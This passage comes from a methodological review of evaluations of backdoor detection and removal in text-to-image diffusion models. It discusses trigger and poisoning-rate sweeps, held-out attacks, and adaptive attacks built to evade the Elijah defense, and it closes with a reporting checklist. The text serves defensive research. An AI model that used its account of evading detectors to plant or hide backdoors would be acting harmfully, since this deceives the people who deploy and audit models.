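By this formula, FTT caught every triggered prompt but also flagged 39% of the clean ones. UFID flagged clean prompts far more often than triggered ones, so it was worse than guessing. These estimates assume that the test had equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, but with any other mix the low accuracies would still mean many errors on clean prompts, triggered prompts or both.

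All four estimates are higher than the alarm rates on the benign model. Planting the backdoor may have changed how the model processes clean prompts, or the two tests may have used different prompts or thresholds. Either way, to measure false alarms, the evaluator needs to test clean prompts on the backdoored model as well as on a benign one.

For example, NaviT2I caught 76.8% of IBA's triggered prompts in the single-object test, but its accuracy was 46.3%. In a balanced test, that means an FPR of 84%, so NaviT2I apparently flagged most prompts, whether or not they had a trigger. This would also explain why its 83% detection rate in the main comparison looks much better than its AUROC of 0.549 in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*. If its FPR were 9.8%, as on the benign model, a detection rate of 83% would require an AUROC of at least 0.75.

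### Sweeps over triggers, poisoning rates and samplers

A sweep varies one condition over a range to find where the defense stops working, whereas an ablation removes part of the defense. An and colleagues ran three sweeps on Elijah. For TrojDiff, they increased the trigger from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 pixels. Elijah detected all seven models and reduced the ASR to zero, while FID rose by 2% to 11%. For BadDiffusion, they varied the poisoning rate from 5% to 90% of the training data, and Elijah again detected all seven models and reduced the ASR to zero.

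These results are encouraging, but each setting had only one model. Even if the seven models were independent, seven successes out of seven are compatible with a failure rate of up to 35%. And since Elijah never failed, the sweeps don't show where its limits are. Truong and Le found those limits by changing the trigger's pattern instead of its size. To show how a defense performs under harder conditions, a good sweep continues until either the defense or the attack fails.

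The poisoning-rate sweep also gives a rough idea of how much the damage measure varies. As the rate increased, FID changed by −7%, +18%, −3%, +15%, +20%, −11% and −7%, with no trend and a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Much of this variation is probably due to randomness in training or to differences in how badly the attack had damaged each model beforehand. If so, a 10-point difference between two cleaning methods, each tested on one model, is weak evidence that one does less damage than the other.

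An and colleagues also tested Elijah with 11 ODE samplers on VillanDiffusion models. The ASR fell to zero for every sampler. FID rose by 14% for DDIM, 25% for two others and 15% for the remaining eight. Such close agreement suggests that the 11 tests were not independent, so averaging them doesn't make the estimate 11 times as reliable. On the same network, good ODE samplers follow nearly the same path from noise to image, so they should produce nearly the same pictures.

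For the same computing time, running three to five random seeds at a few well-chosen settings would be more informative than running one seed at many. For Elijah, the seed affects the starting guess for the trigger, the noise samples and the order of the training images. Like Jiang and colleagues, An and colleagues ran the trigger search and the cleaning only once per model. The sweeps used one model per setting, so we can't tell whether a difference in their results comes from the setting or from chance.

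A sweep can also cover different tasks. BadDiffusion can plant a backdoor in a model that fills in missing parts of a picture. An and colleagues report that Elijah detected and removed such a backdoor, and that the model then filled in missing parts about as well as before.

### Held-out attacks

Defenders rarely know which attack they will face, so a test should include attacks that weren't used to develop the defense. The easiest case is a new model with a known trigger. A new trigger for a known attack is harder, as TERD's results on difficult triggers show. A truly unfamiliar attack breaks an assumption behind the defense, such as the assumption that the attack shifts the noise, which held for every attack in Elijah's own test.

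To test this, an evaluator can group attacks by mechanism and hold out a whole group at a time. For example, the evaluator could train a detector on attacks that use fixed words as triggers, then test it on IBA and the semantic-level attack. Holding out only EvilEdit while training on another attack with a fixed phrase would be a much easier test. The evaluator should exclude the held-out group from both the training data and every decision, including the choice of features, layers and thresholds.

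TrojAI, a program run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, enforces this separation. Teams submit a detector as a program, and the organizers run it on models the teams have never seen. This prevents the kind of tuning that was done on Elijah's λ. But teams that can submit repeatedly and see a score each time can gradually adapt to the hidden test, so organizers should limit the number of submissions and make that number public.

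New attacks are a natural test of older defenses. InviBackdoor breaks Elijah's assumption that the trigger is strong enough to recover, and cleaning had no measured effect in the benchmark. The semantic-level attack breaks the assumption that a trigger consists of particular words. NaviT2I flagged 12.0% of this attack's triggered prompts and 9.8% of prompts for the benign model. For UFID, the rates were 20.1% and 18.7%. Even with 1,000 prompts of each kind, gaps that small could easily be due to chance, so neither detector showed a clear ability to recognize the attack. FTT did a little better, at 25.8% and 11.4%. CDA raised fewer alarms on the attack than on the benign model.

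These numbers come from the attack's developers, who gain from showing that defenses fail. They probably didn't search for detector settings that would catch it. But the result has a convincing explanation, since each detector looks for something the attack doesn't produce. NaviT2I also scored only 22.2% on EvilEdit in the same test, which agrees better with the 61.2% accuracy in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* than with the 94.8% that Li and colleagues reported.

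The attack worked on all 100 test prompts, which GPT-5 wrote as variations of the original ones. With only 100 prompts, the true rate could still be as low as 97%. Five other trigger-target pairs averaged an ASR of 99.9% on v1.5 and 99.6% on Stable Diffusion XL, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of pair.

Triggers based on meaning also make test prompts harder to label, because an incomplete trigger can still activate the backdoor. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that prompts without the trigger's scene activated it 17.8% of the time on v1.5 and 30.0% on XL. For prompts without the subject, the rates were 7.0% and 37.8%. Unrelated prompts never activated it. If an evaluator labels the incomplete prompts as clean, a detector that correctly flags those that activate the backdoor will appear to raise false alarms. It would be fairer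 to label each prompt by whether the model produces the target, using several seeds per prompt because activation is partly random.

### Adaptive attacks

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defense and designs the backdoor to avoid it. This is a much stronger test than a held-out attack, which may evade a defense only by accident. Anyone who publishes a defense should expect adaptive attacks, because attackers can read how it works.

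An and colleagues tried to defeat Elijah in two ways. First, they added Elijah's loss to the attack's training to suppress the shift at the first generation step, but the backdoor didn't form because it relies on that shift. Second, since Elijah examines only the first step, they kept that step clean and introduced the shift one step later. This also failed, because the clean first step didn't pass on the shift that later steps depend on.

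The second attempt supports Elijah's design because it suggests that looking at a single step is less risky than it seems, at least for attacks that work through a shift in the noise. Neither attempt rules out a better attack. An and colleagues don't report how many settings they tried or how high the ASR was, so it's unclear whether the attacks came close to succeeding. They also had little reason to keep trying once their own defense had survived. The later results with difficult and invisible triggers suggest that Elijah's weakness was in recovering the trigger, which neither attempt targeted.

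An adaptive test is more convincing when it shows the whole tradeoff between evasion and success. If an attack has a weight for how strongly it avoids the detector, the evaluator can vary that weight and report the ASR, detection rate and clean-image quality at each value. A failed attack at one extreme value is weak evidence for the defense, because a moderate value might keep most of the ASR and still lower the detection rate. Truong and Le set a good example in one respect when they attacked PureDiffusion, because they measured each of its two tests separately.

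Ideally, people other than the defense's developers should run these attacks, with a stated budget of time and computing power. The attackers should know everything except the random seeds and any secret the defender can realistically keep. If an attack succeeds, the developers can change their method, but the changed version needs a new adaptive test because it was developed in response to the old attack.

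### What to report

The following details would let a reader compare one defense with another without rerunning both.

| Part of the evaluation | What to report |
|---|---|
| Access and data | Weights or queries only; clean images, prompts and reference models, the same for every method in a group |
| Attacks | Trigger, target, poisoning rate, sampler and guidance scale; ASR or MSE before any defense |
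| Tuning | Settings tried for each method, and the models used to choose them |
| Thresholds | One rule for all detectors; TPR for each attack; FPR on clean prompts for both backdoored and benign models |
| Cleaning | ASR, image quality and prompt accuracy before and after, with a clean model's values for reference |
| Simple baselines | Fine-tuning with the same data and number of updates; pruning at several ratios |
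| Ablations | One part changed at a time; cleaning repeated with the true trigger |
| Sweeps | Range tested, point of failure, and spread over at least three seeds |
| Held-out attacks | Which mechanisms played no part in training, tuning or threshold choice |
| Adaptive attacks | Who ran them, the budget, and the ASR and detection rate for every attempt, including failures |
| Cost | Time and peak memory on the same hardware |
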